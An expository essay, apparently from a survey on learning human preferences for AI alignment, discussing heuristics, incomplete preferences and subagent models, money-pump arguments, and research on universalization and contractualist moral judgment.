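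Lieder and Griffiths have to assume that the theorist knows how much time and effort thinking takes and which heuristics the person has, and has learned both independently of the choices to be explained. Otherwise, the theorist could make any choice look rational by assuming that thinking takes a suitable amount of time and effort. Lieder and Griffiths must also assume that the person has come to use good heuristics. Working out the best one each time would take more effort than it saved, so evolution or experience must have done most of the selecting. She may then keep using a rule after the environment it suited has changed, and resource rationality no longer fits her behaviour unless the theorist counts the effort of relearning.

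Resource-rational explanations also assume the utility function. The calculation about the kettle starts from how much each kettle is worth to the woman, and it would work the same way whatever those values were. Resource rationality therefore shows that heuristics are compatible with a stable utility function, which weakens the argument from heuristics to many separate values. But it gives no independent reason to think that the function exists. It also doesn't explain the man who eats fruit at work and chocolate at the cinema, since he isn't saving effort in either place.

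### Inferring goals from someone who follows a rule

A preference learner can mistake an act that came from a rule for one that came from a plan. Suppose Bob has walked home from work by the same route for months. When the council opens a shortcut, he keeps taking the old route.

An observer who uses inverse planning considers two hypotheses. If Bob only wants to get home, the shortcut is better for him by 2. If he also enjoys the river on the old route, the old route is better by 1. By the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, Bob takes the old route with a probability of 12% under the first hypothesis and 73% under the second. The observer initially assigns a 10% probability to the second hypothesis. After seeing Bob take the old route one evening, the observer raises this probability to 41%, and after three evenings to 96%. A machine that acted on this conclusion might send Bob along the old route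 for years.

Now suppose the observer thinks there is a 50% chance each evening that Bob is walking out of habit and doesn't consider the shortcut. Bob then has a 56% chance of taking the old route if he only wants to get home and an 87% chance if he loves the river. After three evenings on the old route, the probability that he loves the river is only 29%. The three walks are the same as before, so the difference comes from the observer's model of Bob's behaviour.

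People make the first observer's mistake too. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016), 264 people saw a map on which someone walked home by the shortest route, either twice or eight times, before a shortcut opened. Of those who had seen two walks, 94% predicted that the walker would take the shortcut, as did 86% of those who had seen eight. In an earlier study of virtual mazes, most people who had repeated a route nine times overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available. A commute isn't a virtual maze, so the true rate for Bob is uncertain, but the participants seem to have overestimated how much people plan. Once they learned that the walker had stuck to the old route, about half of them mentioned habit or routine in their explanations, so they understood the idea but hadn't applied it when making their predictions.

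Some AI researchers have tried to build more realistic planners into goal inference. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) points out that the Boltzmann rule allows for random slips but not for people's systematic planning errors. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) instead models a person as someone who searches for a plan with limited effort, carries out part of it, and then plans again. The algorithm keeps a set of guesses about the person's goal and current plan. As the person acts, it extends the guesses that fit and gives less weight to the others.

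*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) applies the idea to someone who forgets her keys and locks herself out. If picking up the keys carries an effort penalty of 0.5 and getting locked out a penalty of 5, a person who planned the whole evening would leave without the keys about 1% of the time. An observer who assumes such planning should therefore start to suspect that she doesn't mean to come back. If she planned only as far as the front door, she would leave without them 62% of the time, and the observer learns almost nothing about whether she wants to return.

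These models still need a list of goals to choose from, but *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) relaxes this requirement. Its observer model is shown someone stacking lettered blocks. When an "i" goes on top of an "n", the model generates candidate words such as "pink", then checks whether a bounded planner trying to spell each word would be likely to make the observed moves.

A bounded-planning model explains the forgotten keys well, and it could explain Bob's behavior if it let him reuse yesterday's plan without checking it. It explains take-the-best less well, because someone who chooses a flat by its first distinguishing feature is using a different procedure rather than planning too little. The 2021 study also measured how well such models match the goals that human observers infer, but a match wouldn't show that those goals are correct. Gershman's participants would have expected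 Bob to take the shortcut. Someone could test whether Bob likes the river by telling him about the shortcut and seeing which way he walks home.

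## Incomplete preferences and divided minds

The methods described so far assume that a person who compares two options either prefers one or likes both equally. The person who couldn't say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda did neither, so decision theorists would call her preferences incomplete. No single utility function can describe such preferences, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

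### Gaps and ties

From the outside, a gap in someone's preferences looks like a tie, where she values two options equally. Philosophers tell the two apart by making one option slightly better. Elliott Thornley gives two examples in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Someone who doesn't mind which of two pots of ten one-dollar bills she gets will want the first pot once it contains an eleventh. But if she can't choose between a Fabergé egg and the return of her long-lost wedding album, she probably still won't be able to choose when a dollar is added to the egg. If she valued the egg and the album equally, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg, so if it doesn't, she has a gap.

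Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, discussed this difficulty in 1954. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) recounts that he chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". Nobody prefers A to B and B to A at once, so this relation always holds in at least one direction, which makes it complete. But if a person's preferences have gaps, the relation isn't transitive. She doesn't prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, or the album to the plain egg. Transitivity would then require that she not prefer the egg with a dollar to the plain egg, but she does.

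Noise in people's choices complicates the test. Suppose the woman does have a utility function, under which the egg and the album have equal utility and a dollar adds 0.1. By the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the extra dollar raises her chance of choosing the egg from 50% to only 52.5%, and an experimenter would need more than a thousand choices to notice. The rule also implies that she would choose the plain egg over the egg with a dollar 47.5% of the time. Nobody does that, so this version of the rule must be wrong. But a noisy chooser who compares similar things more accurately than dissimilar ones would behave much like someone with a gap in her preferences.

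Experimenters have therefore tried letting people put off choosing. In 2006, the economists Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let participants pay a small cost to postpone a choice between lotteries. They concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete, since someone who likes both lotteries equally has no reason to pay. But someone who finds choosing unpleasant might also pay. Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues later compared people who had to choose between goods with people who could pay a little to defer. Those who could defer were generally more consistent in the choices they made. This could be because being forced to choose where preferences are incomplete produces inconsistency, but a noisy utility maximiser who skipped the near-ties would also become more consistent.

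Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti ran an experiment in which people could say that they had no ranking of two gambles. A large minority did so at least once, but not often. The experiments make a fair case that some people have gaps in their preferences even in small matters, but none fully rules out noise.

### Sets of utility functions

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962, corrected in 1964 and 2019), Aumann adapted von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory by dropping completeness, the assumption that people can rank every pair of options. He thought it perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, because it describes real people badly and is hard to accept even as an ideal. He kept a utility function in which p has a higher expected utility than q whenever a person prefers p to q, but p can also have the higher expected utility when she has no ranking of the two.

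Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 how to avoid losing that information, by using a whole set of utility functions U:

p ≽ q ⇔ Σₖ pₖ·u(xₖ) ≥ Σₖ qₖ·u(xₖ) for every u in U.

An agent's incomplete preferences can sometimes be represented by a set of utility functions. She weakly prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected value. If some functions favour p and others favour q, she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan 2022) gives the conditions under which such a set exists. When there are finitely many outcomes, it exists if and only if her preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a version of continuity. With infinitely many outcomes, these conditions are generally not enough. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is the special case in which the set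 contains one function.

Suppose a woman judges jobs by two functions, one for her career and one for her family life:

| Job | Career | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 8 | 2 |
| Capital with a raise | 8.5 | 2 |
| Home town | 3 | 7 |
| Regional office | 5 | 4 |

She prefers the capital with a raise to the capital without one, since the raise helps her career and doesn't hurt her family. She has no preference between the capital and her home town, and the raise doesn't change that.

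Taken literally, these two functions imply that no raise, however large, could decide the matter. It is more realistic to suppose that she gives career a weight between 40% and 60% and can't be more precise. At 40%, the capital scores 4.4 and her home town 5.4. At 60%, the capital scores 5.6 and her home town 4.6. She still has a gap in her preferences, but a large enough raise would now close it. A raise that added 2.5 to the capital's career score would bring it level with her home town even at a weight of 40%, and any larger raise would make her prefer the capital.

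Lotteries cause trouble for this approach. If the woman tosses a coin between the capital and her home town, her expected scores are 5.5 for career and 4.5 for family. Both beat the regional office, so by the original two functions she should prefer the toss. Yet she has no preference between the regional office and either job the toss could give her. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) defends the principle that if she prefers a lottery to some option, she must prefer at least one of the lottery's possible results to that option, which rules this case out. The paper proves that a person with gaps over a rich enough range of options can't obey both this principle and independence. Since every set of utility functions obeys independence, anyone who finds the principle compelling needs another way to describe gaps.

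*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, by Francis and Gustafsson, discusses a related pair of principles. Suppose one coin toss gives the woman the capital on heads and her home town on tails, while another gives her the home town with a raise on heads and the capital with a raise on tails. The second toss offers the same chances of better jobs, which seems reason enough to prefer it, and both of her functions rank it higher. But whichever way the coin lands, she will have no preference between the jobs the two tosses offer. By a principle that Francis and Gustafsson call Statewise Maximality, she may therefore decline to prefer either toss.

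She could also close her gaps by judging each option by its worse score. The capital then scores 2, her home town 3 and the regional office 4, so she can rank all three. But the toss between the capital and her home town scores 4.5, more than either job alone. This violates independence, which implies that mixing a worse job into a better one can't improve it. Danan finds the same trade-off for a society whose members have gaps in their preferences. The society can keep independence and leave some options unranked, or rank everything by the least favourable criterion and give up independence.

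These examples all assume she knows the odds. Nau, in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, also covers people whose beliefs are unsettled, and represents their preferences by a set of expected utilities in which both the probabilities and the utilities can vary.

### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in *Why Subagents?* (2019) thinking of each function in such a set as belonging to a subagent, a part of the mind with its own goals. His example is a committee that orders pizza. One member wants pepperoni whether or not there are mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms whether or not there is pepperoni. They change their order only if neither objects. They will swap plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both, but they won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. An indifferent person, by contrast, would swap one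 for the other and back again without getting anything extra.

Wentworth points out that such a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of members needed, which is two for the pizzas.

The committee model can also represent preferences that depend on the past. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston when she has come from Washington, but Boston to New York when she has come from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits New York into two states, "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia". She can't move directly between these states, so she needs no preference between them. This leads him to hypothesise that, in most situations, human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee whose members each maximise a utility function.

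The mathematics alone doesn't support that hypothesis. It shows only that a person whose preferences have no cycles acts as if she had a committee in her head, which is the same kind of claim that Friedman made about billiards players. Wentworth goes further. He expects that an AI able to work out a person's preferences from a complete map of her brain's connections would find several optimisers negotiating, rather than one. Nobody can yet run that test. For now, the explanation depends mostly on the veto, because subagents that can settle their differences in any way, including by taking turns to seize control, can produce almost any behaviour, even cycles.

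The veto can explain why someone stays for years in a job that she wouldn't have chosen over the alternatives, since every move would mean giving up something she cares about. But it doesn't explain why the shopper in the sweets aisle takes the chocolate, because her concern for her health should have vetoed it. Shard theory fits her better, since it doesn't treat shards as full subagents and gives none of them a veto. The committee model also doesn't determine what someone will choose if she starts with no pizza and must pick pepperoni or mushroom. Wentworth accepts this, and says that the choice would depend on details that the preferences leave out.

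### Trading down

A person with gaps in her preferences may seem easy to exploit. Suppose the woman has the job in the capital with a raise, and her employer offers to move her to her home town. She has no preference between the two jobs, so she may accept. He then offers her the capital job again, without the raise. She has no preference between these two either, so she may accept again and end up with her old job at lower pay. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this kind in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discusses it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

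Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If a sensible person can have incomplete preferences, those arguments don't apply to her, and no argument has yet shown that she must have a utility function.

Thornley objects that the pump doesn't force the woman with two jobs to do anything. The car buyer with cyclic preferences paid each time because she preferred the next car, but the woman could refuse either offer without going against her preferences. To avoid the pump, she only needs a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. If she has given up the capital with a raise, she will refuse the capital without one and stay in her home town.

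Thornley proves that the policy never makes her choose against her own preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows in advance which offers are coming, and that she can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose she can keep A, or give it up for a choice between B and C. She will give up A only if she doesn't prefer it to both B and C. If she prefers A to B, the policy requires her to take C. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, she would also prefer A to C, and she wouldn't have given up A.

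The policy makes her choices depend on her history. Suppose two women with the same preferences each have the home-town job and can swap it for the lower-paid job in the capital. The first has just given up the better-paid job in the capital, so she refuses. The second never had that job and might accept or refuse. A preference learner that saw only this choice would wrongly infer that the first woman prefers her home town.

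Wentworth's committee also escapes the pump, because the member who cares about her career would veto the first move. But it can miss opportunities. Suppose she has the job in the capital without a raise, and knows that if she moves home her old employer will offer the raise to get her back. The committee blocks the move home, so she never gets the raise. Thornley proposes comparing whole sequences of trades, discarding any that ends in something worse than another sequence would have given her, and choosing freely among the rest. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) defends a similar rule for choosing among complete plans. The paper distinguishes a person whose preferences never compel her to accept a sure loss from one who also never passes up a sure gain, and derives conditions under which the rule ensures these properties.

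A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that someone who chooses a plan at the start has in effect already filled in her preferences. Thornley answers this kind of objection by noting that a person who follows his rule might trade A for B, trade B back for A, and then decline a slightly improved B. Nobody with a complete ranking would do that, because trading in both directions would show that she liked A and B equally, and she would then accept the improved B. He concedes that as a person following his rule turns down more options, her policy may eventually leave her as little freedom as a complete ranking would, though this could take a very long time.

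Bradley (2015) sets a still weaker standard for rationality in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. In his view, a rational person's preferences need be neither complete nor transitive, but they must satisfy Suzumura consistency, which forbids cycles that contain a strict preference. This would still rule out the car buyer's preferences.

### Whether the members would merge

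Four years after *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the members of a committee would do better by signing a contract that turned them into a single utility maximiser. They again use pizza, this time for two people who value the toppings as follows:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
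| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

David and John start with a plain pizza, worth 0 to each, and swap pizzas whenever both prefer the new one. Suppose that half the time someone offers them anchovy and then pepperoni. They accept the anchovy, but David vetoes the pepperoni. The other half of the time, someone offers them mushroom and then anchovy. They accept the mushroom, but John vetoes the anchovy. They end up with anchovy half the time and mushroom half the time, which is worth 2 on average to David and 1.5 to John.

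Suppose they agree beforehand that David will give up his veto on pepperoni if John gives up his on anchovy. They end up with pepperoni half the time and anchovy half the time. This is worth 2.5 to David and 2 to John, so both gain. The contract also gives them a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

If the offers are not equally likely, the contract can include a random element. Suppose the sequence with pepperoni comes up twice as often as the other. They can then toss a coin when they sign to decide whether David's promise binds him. They still end up with anchovy two thirds of the time, but the remaining third is now pepperoni instead of mushroom.

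Wentworth and Lorell generalise this. Whenever someone prefers B to A and has no preference between a third option and either of them, she could gain by adopting the missing preferences, possibly at random. If she has no such trio of options, a utility function already describes her. They conclude that people and groups with incomplete preferences have an incentive to become utility maximisers. They present this as an intuitive argument and admit several weaknesses. A group's members have to agree about which offers are likely. Oddly, they also have to ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract.

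Thornley's reply focuses on the short-sightedness. If David and John can see which offers are coming, they can accept the anchovy as a step towards the pepperoni and need no contract. If they can't, they won't know that they missed anything, so they will feel no pressure to change. Wentworth answers that real people are between these extremes, because they have some idea which offers might come but don't know which will.

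So suppose the woman in the capital thinks there is a 50% chance that moving home will lead to an offer of her old job with a raise. Moving can't leave her with a job that she ranks below her present one, and it might leave her with a better one. If she ought to take every gamble of that kind, then her gaps do cost her something whenever she stays put. But Thornley shows that a rule requiring this leads to a cycle. By that rule, she would have to prefer:

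- her home town to a coin toss that gives her the home town with a pay cut on heads and the capital with a raise on tails
- that toss to the capital
- the capital to a toss that gives her the capital with a pay cut on heads and the home town with a raise on tails
- that last toss to her home town, where she started.

Thornley's argument seems to me the stronger one about a single person who plans ahead, while the contract seems the better model of two people who can enforce one. The parts of a mind have no court to enforce their agreements. Most dieters have at some time made themselves a promise that other parts of their mind then broke.

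### How many rankings it takes

A mind could also be divided into rankings that it uses one at a time, unlike a committee, whose members have to agree. The man who eats fruit at work and chocolate at the cinema could have two rankings, with the place determining which he uses. Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler asked in 2002 how many rankings someone would need if she could use a different one for each menu. They proved that n − 1 rankings can explain any pattern of choices among n options.

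Suppose a canteen sells soup, pasta, curry and salad, and a customer takes pasta when all four are available. Three rankings are enough to explain any choice he might make from a shorter menu. One puts soup first, one pasta and one curry, and all three put salad second. If he takes soup, pasta or curry, the ranking that puts that dish first explains it. If he takes salad, at least one of the other dishes must have been missing, because he takes pasta from the full menu. The ranking that puts the missing dish first then makes salad the best of what was left.

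Multiple rankings therefore explain nothing if a theorist can use as many as she likes. But Kalai and colleagues also showed that as the number of options, n, grows, nearly all possible patterns of choice need the full n − 1 rankings. If two rankings explained someone's choices among twenty dishes, that would be a striking fact about him. The explanation would be more useful still if the theorist could predict which ranking he would use in each situation, as with the canteen and the cinema.

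### Choosing without a common scale

Walasek and Brown (2023) argue in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that people have no general scale for comparing everything they value. Instead, people compare options by what the paper, following Chang, calls covering values, such as how good someone is at research or at teaching. Suppose a university is choosing between two candidates. One scores 62 on a citation index and gets a teaching rating of 4 out of 10 from students, while the other scores 40 and 7. Without a general scale, nobody can say whether the first candidate's 22-point lead in citations outweighs the second's 3-point lead in teaching.

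If that is right, precise scores on each value are of little use, since no one can add them up. A person might as well remember only which option ranks first, second and third on each. But rankings are hard to combine. Walasek and Brown give the example of three flats, where 1 is best:

| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rent | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Size | 2 | 3 | 1 |

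Suppose someone compares three flats on location, size and rent, and prefers whichever of two flats is better on most criteria. Flat 1 beats flat 2 on location and size, flat 2 beats flat 3 on location and rent, and flat 3 beats flat 1 on rent and size, so their preferences are cyclic. In a second example, there are seven criteria. Flat 1 seems best because it comes first on three of them, while the other two flats come first on two each. But when flat 2 is no longer available, flat 3 beats flat 1 on four of the seven.

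The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no way of combining rankings avoids every such problem. He was thinking of voters, but Walasek and Brown apply his theorem to the criteria in one person's head. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a complete and transitive one while meeting three conditions:

- If all the criteria favour one option over another, so does the overall ranking.
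- The ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- No single criterion always decides.

Walasek and Brown conclude that people without a common scale are bound to be inconsistent at times.

The theorem is less restrictive for a person than for a country. A country has good reason to avoid a dictator, but a person who always puts location first, and uses rent only to break ties, is consistent and may be content. Or she can give up completeness by leaving some flats unranked, as the pizza committee does. Walasek and Brown add that the theorem doesn't apply if people have more than rankings to go on, or if their rankings fit a certain regular pattern.

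Walasek and Brown's evidence that people lack a common scale is suggestive. In the studies they cite, what people will pay for relief from pain depends strongly on how much money they have available, and people's judgements of punitive damages are erratic unless someone supplies a scale. A defender of utility functions can answer that money matters less to people who have more of it, and that few people have practice setting damages. Walasek and Brown acknowledge that they can't prove there is no common scale, and claim only that its absence would make such findings less puzzling.

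The psychologist Jonathan Baron argues that easy choices show that people do make trade-offs. A pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would accept treatment without hesitation if it raised her risk of miscarriage by one in 100,000. Walasek and Brown reply that she could reach the same decision by a rule that never weighs one value against the other. Such a rule is possible, but it would also have to cover risks of one in 1,000 and one in ten. If her answer changes as the risk rises, she is treating a large enough risk to one value as outweighing the other, even if she can't say exactly where the line is. Her preferences would then look like those of the woman who gave career a weight of between 40% and 60%, with clear answers at either end and none in the middle.

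## Moral rules and the question "what if everyone did that?"

A pregnant woman who weighs a treatment against the risk of miscarriage is judging it by its consequences. Many moral judgements seem to work differently. People who think it wrong to skip an election usually know that their own vote will almost certainly not decide it. When pressed, they ask what would happen if everybody stayed at home. Moral psychologists call this reasoning universalization.

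### The new fishing hook

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, studied this question using acts that harm nobody if a few people do them but harm everyone if many do. In their main story, twenty people on holiday fish in a lake, and a new hook that catches far more fish comes on sale. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens. If more than seven do, the fish will die out by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook, and he has asked all the others and knows that none of them will. In one version, they aren't interested because they have enough fish. In the other, they would all like to use the hook but have decided against it because they worry about the lake.

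The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and excluded 394 who failed control questions. Of the rest, 76% thought John could use the hook when nobody else wanted it, but only 44% thought so when everybody did. John's action and its consequences are the same in both versions.

Their model of these judgements is

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ·(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + b)),

where nᵢ is the number of people who would use the hook if they felt free to, and U(n) is the total utility of everyone at the lake when n people use it. The number τ measures how strongly the difference in utility affects the judgement, and b is a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. This is the Boltzmann rule again, but the two options are imaginary worlds, one in which everybody feels bound to leave the hook alone and one in which everybody feels free to use it. Suppose τ = 1, b = 0 and U(0) = 0. If only John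 is interested and his extra fish are worth 1, the probability of approval is 73%. If all twenty are interested and the loss of the fish makes U(20) = −3, it is 5%.

The model counts the people who want to act because the question "what if everyone did that?" gives silly answers if taken literally. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone is already free to become one and most people don't want to.

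Simpler models can't explain the difference between the two versions. A model that compares the lake with and without John's hook predicts the same judgement in both. So does a model in which people only apply existing rules, because the lake has no rule about hooks. Pessimism about other people doesn't explain the difference either. A pessimist who assumes that everyone wanting the hook will eventually use it should approve of John using it, because the nineteen others would doom the fish with or without him.

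Participants might also have guessed from the others' restraint that people at the lake disapprove of the hook. To test this, Levine and colleagues told a new group that all the others would like the hook but were committed to traditional fishing. The versions differed only in whether heavy use would harm the fish. When it wouldn't, 93% approved of John's using the hook, compared with 51% when it would.

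People might still think John is being unfair, since he can use the hook safely only because the others hold back. A third experiment makes this explanation less likely. John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if too many people used it. He would lose nothing if the fish died, so he gains nothing from the others' restraint. Even so, approval fell from 71% when nobody else wanted the oil to 42% when everyone did. People were apparently thinking about the harm to everyone who used the lake.

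These are averages, and most people didn't judge this way. In a fourth experiment, 350 participants each judged John's act six times, with a different number of interested people each time. Fifty-five percent always approved and 18% always disapproved. Some of those who always disapproved may have thought that even one hook would do harm, as about 15% of people in a separate survey did. Only 27% changed their answers, mostly when the number of interested people passed the threshold for harm. The outcome-based and rule-based models predict constant answers, so they describe the other 73% better.

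The universalization model fitted the 27% well, and it fitted better still when the researchers replaced their idealised U(n) with other people's ratings of how bad each number of hooks would be. The Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better, fell from 621 to 609. This comparison is between two versions of universalization, and it covers only people whom the researchers selected because their answers varied. It is good evidence that these people were thinking about the harm of general use, but no evidence about everyone else.

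The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had argued that people usually need philosophical training to reason like this. Levine and colleagues tested 191 children aged 4 to 11 on Boston Common with stories such as one about Jimmy, who wants a stone from a path for his collection. In one version he is the only child who wants a stone, and in the other all the children want one but have decided to leave the path intact. On the first story they heard, children were more likely to approve when only Jimmy wanted a stone, and this didn't vary reliably with age. But of the 180 who judged two stories, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 changed their answer in the predicted direction and 11 in the opposite direction. The children's stories had no version in which taking many stones did no harm, so some children may just have been following the other children's example.

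### When people break a rule

The lake had no rule about hooks, but most situations have rules, and people have to decide when to make exceptions. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied queues at a deli, an airport and a toilet. They expected people to let a customer go to the front for tap water but not for another soda, even if serving either would take equally long. Their 301 participants judged 25 such cases between them, and rated how each exception would affect the people in the queue and how things would go if everyone in that situation went to the front. Approval correlated most strongly with this last rating.

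The correlation could also arise because people who already approve of an exception rate its effects more kindly. Participants gave the same judgements whether they rated the effects before or after judging. Awad and colleagues suspect this is because people had already thought about the effects when they judged, but the result would be the same if the ratings had nothing to do with the judgements. The researchers also conclude that people weren't following a simple rule, because the share who approved varied gradually from case to case. But each participant could only answer yes or no, and people who each followed a different strict rule could produce the same gradual variation.

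Awad and colleagues represent such judgements by adapting conditional preference networks, which consist of statements like "if meat is served, I prefer red wine to white". These statements rank the options within a context without assigning them numbers, and can leave options from different contexts unranked. The adapted version adds variables for the situation and for the person's evaluation of it. This fits the view that values depend on context, but the network's preference tables can become very large. If a judgement depends directly on ten yes-or-no facts, the full table has 1,024 rows.

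People can also decide on exceptions by imagining what the parties would agree to if they could negotiate, which psychologists call virtual bargaining. In one experiment reviewed in *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025), a stranger offers someone a large sum, such as $1 million, to paint a neighbour's house blue without asking the neighbour. Many participants thought it acceptable to take the offer if the money was enough to compensate the neighbour, especially if the neighbour was a reasonable person. They thought it better to give the money to the neighbour than to charity, so they weren't only concerned with doing the most good.

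Imagined agreements can also favour the stronger party. Le Pargneux and Fiery Cushman gave people stories, such as one in which two colleagues share a taxi and have to decide who gets dropped off first. In five experiments, people's moral judgements favoured whoever had more bargaining power. A preference learner that treated these judgements as a guide to fairness would learn to favour the stronger party too.

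### Rules as a substitute for bargaining

Contractualism is the view that morality consists of what people would agree to for their mutual benefit. Negotiating over everything would take far too long, even in imagination. Levine, Nick Chater and others therefore proposed resource-rational contractualism in 2024, which extends Lieder and Griffiths's account of heuristics to morality. On this theory, following rules is a quick way to approximate the agreement people would reach by bargaining. Universalization and virtual bargaining take more effort but approximate it more closely.

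Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should work this way too. The system should choose the method m that maximises

E[Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N − C(m)],

where Δu is how much each of the N people gains from the resulting arrangement, compared with no agreement, and C(m) is the cost of using the method. The product of the gains comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining.

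Suppose the stranger offers $100,000 and the new paint would be as bad for the neighbour as losing $10,000. The product of their gains is largest if the neighbour gets $55,000, which leaves each of them $45,000 better off. In thousands of dollars, the product is 45 × 45 = 2,025. If working this out would take time and trouble worth $300, or 0.3, it is worth doing. If the offer is only $11,000, the best split gives each a gain of $500, and the product is 0.25. That is less than 0.3, so it is better just to follow the rule against painting other people's houses.

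The formula is flawed because its answer depends on the units. In dollars, the second product is 500 × 500 = 250,000 and the cost is 300, so bargaining is now worthwhile. Taking the square root of the product, or the Nth root for N people, would fix this, because the root is $500, which exceeds $300 in any currency. Levine, Franklin and colleagues present the formula as only one way to make the idea precise.

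Le Pargneux describes a test of the theory by Trujillo and colleagues, who varied the stakes in the house-painting story. About a third of participants switched between following the rule and bargaining, as the theory predicts, while a third always followed the rule and a third always bargained. This is fair evidence that some people choose between the methods according to the stakes, but a theory of how everyone judges would also have to explain the other two thirds.

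Levine, Franklin and colleagues also tested language models on 240 cases, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when the colleague can't be reached. In half of them, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to apply rules did well on the ordinary cases and badly on these exceptions. Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly everything right but wrote the most text. Models told to choose a method first were in between. However, the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, and for the exceptions they used the result of an imagined bargain. So the experiment shows that language models can follow these instructions, but not that bargaining gives the right answers or that people reason this way.

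### Learning a rule from a few cases

People often learn a rule after seeing only a few others break it, and Bayes' rule suggests how. Suppose a newcomer to the lake knows of eight modern kinds of tackle and thinks it equally likely that the locals forbid all eight or only the two most powerful hooks. She then sees a warden tell off three anglers, each for using one of those two hooks. If the wider rule were in force and people broke it with all eight kinds equally often, the chance that all three had used one of those hooks would be (2/8)³ = 1/64. Under the narrower rule, it would be 1. Her probability for the narrower rule therefore rises from 50% to 98%.

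She has learned so much because the warden never told anyone off for using other tackle. If nobody at the lake owned any of the other six kinds, the three incidents would be equally likely under both rules, and she would have learned nothing about which one was in force.

It is harder to say which rules she should consider. Levine and colleagues point out that when John uses the hook, the principle behind his act could be "everybody may use the hook", "everybody named John may use it" or "everybody may use it on July 17". The second would do no harm if everyone accepted it, since there are few Johns at the lake. We could reject it on the grounds that if John may make an exception for his own name, so may everyone else, and then the fish die out. That requires a view about which exceptions are fair, which the formula doesn't include.

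Knowing the reason for a rule helps people apply it to new cases. If the newcomer knows that the locals ban the hooks to protect the fish, she can infer that they would also object to a powerful new net. The reason for a rule can also justify exceptions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues imagine a town that forbids noise after 10 p.m., where all the neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve. A police officer who knew about the agreement, and saw the rule as a substitute for such agreements, could let the party go on.

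### Writing the rule as a reward

A reward function with weights on the number of fish John catches and the number left in the lake cannot reproduce the judgements about him. Using the hook gets the same reward in both versions of the story, because both numbers are the same, so no choice of weights can make it acceptable in one and wrong in the other. The versions differ only in what nineteen other people would do if they felt free to, and none of them does it in either version.

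A defender of reward functions can add this to the description of the situation. The others' wishes are facts, and John knows them. The reward for using the hook could then be his own gain minus some multiple of the harm if everyone who wanted the hook used it. Economists already write utility functions of this kind. The version that Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed for games between two players is

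u(x, y) = (1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x),

where π(x, y) is what a player receives if she does x and the other does y. The last term, π(x, x), is what she would receive if both did as she does. The number κ, between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about this. Economists call such preferences Kantian, after Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow.

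Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 4 and the other gets 0. A selfish player always cheats. If the other player cheats, cooperating is worth 3κ to a Kantian and cheating is worth 1, so she cooperates if κ is above ⅓. The threshold is the same if the other player cooperates, since cooperating is then worth 3 and cheating is worth 4 − 3κ.

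But a player who adds a fraction of the other's winnings to her own also cooperates whenever that fraction is above ⅓, so researchers need games with other payoffs to distinguish the two motives. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) reports that van Leeuwen and Alger estimated a model with both motives in 2024, and that it explained people's behaviour better than a model with either one alone. The 2025 paper uses the same combination to explain why people reject low offers in the ultimatum game, although both players then get nothing. The combined model accounts for some results that earlier models did not. A model with more parameters usually fits better, so a stronger test would be to estimate κ in some games and use it to predict the same people's choices in others.

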